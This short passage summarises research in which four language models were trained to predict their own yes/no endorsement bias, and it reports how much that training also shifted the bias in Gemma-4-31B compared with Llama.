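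In another experiment, training models to predict their own behaviour did change that behaviour, because a model's self-knowledge and its behaviour depend on the same weights. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how much more readily each one endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". All four became better at predicting this tendency in themselves. The tendency hardly changed in Gemma-4-31B, whose new predictions matched both its old and its new behaviour, with correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95. It changed about five times as much in Llama, whose two correlations differed by 0.2. A model that changed this much would need further rounds of measurement and training, which would converge only if each round changed its behaviour less than the one before.
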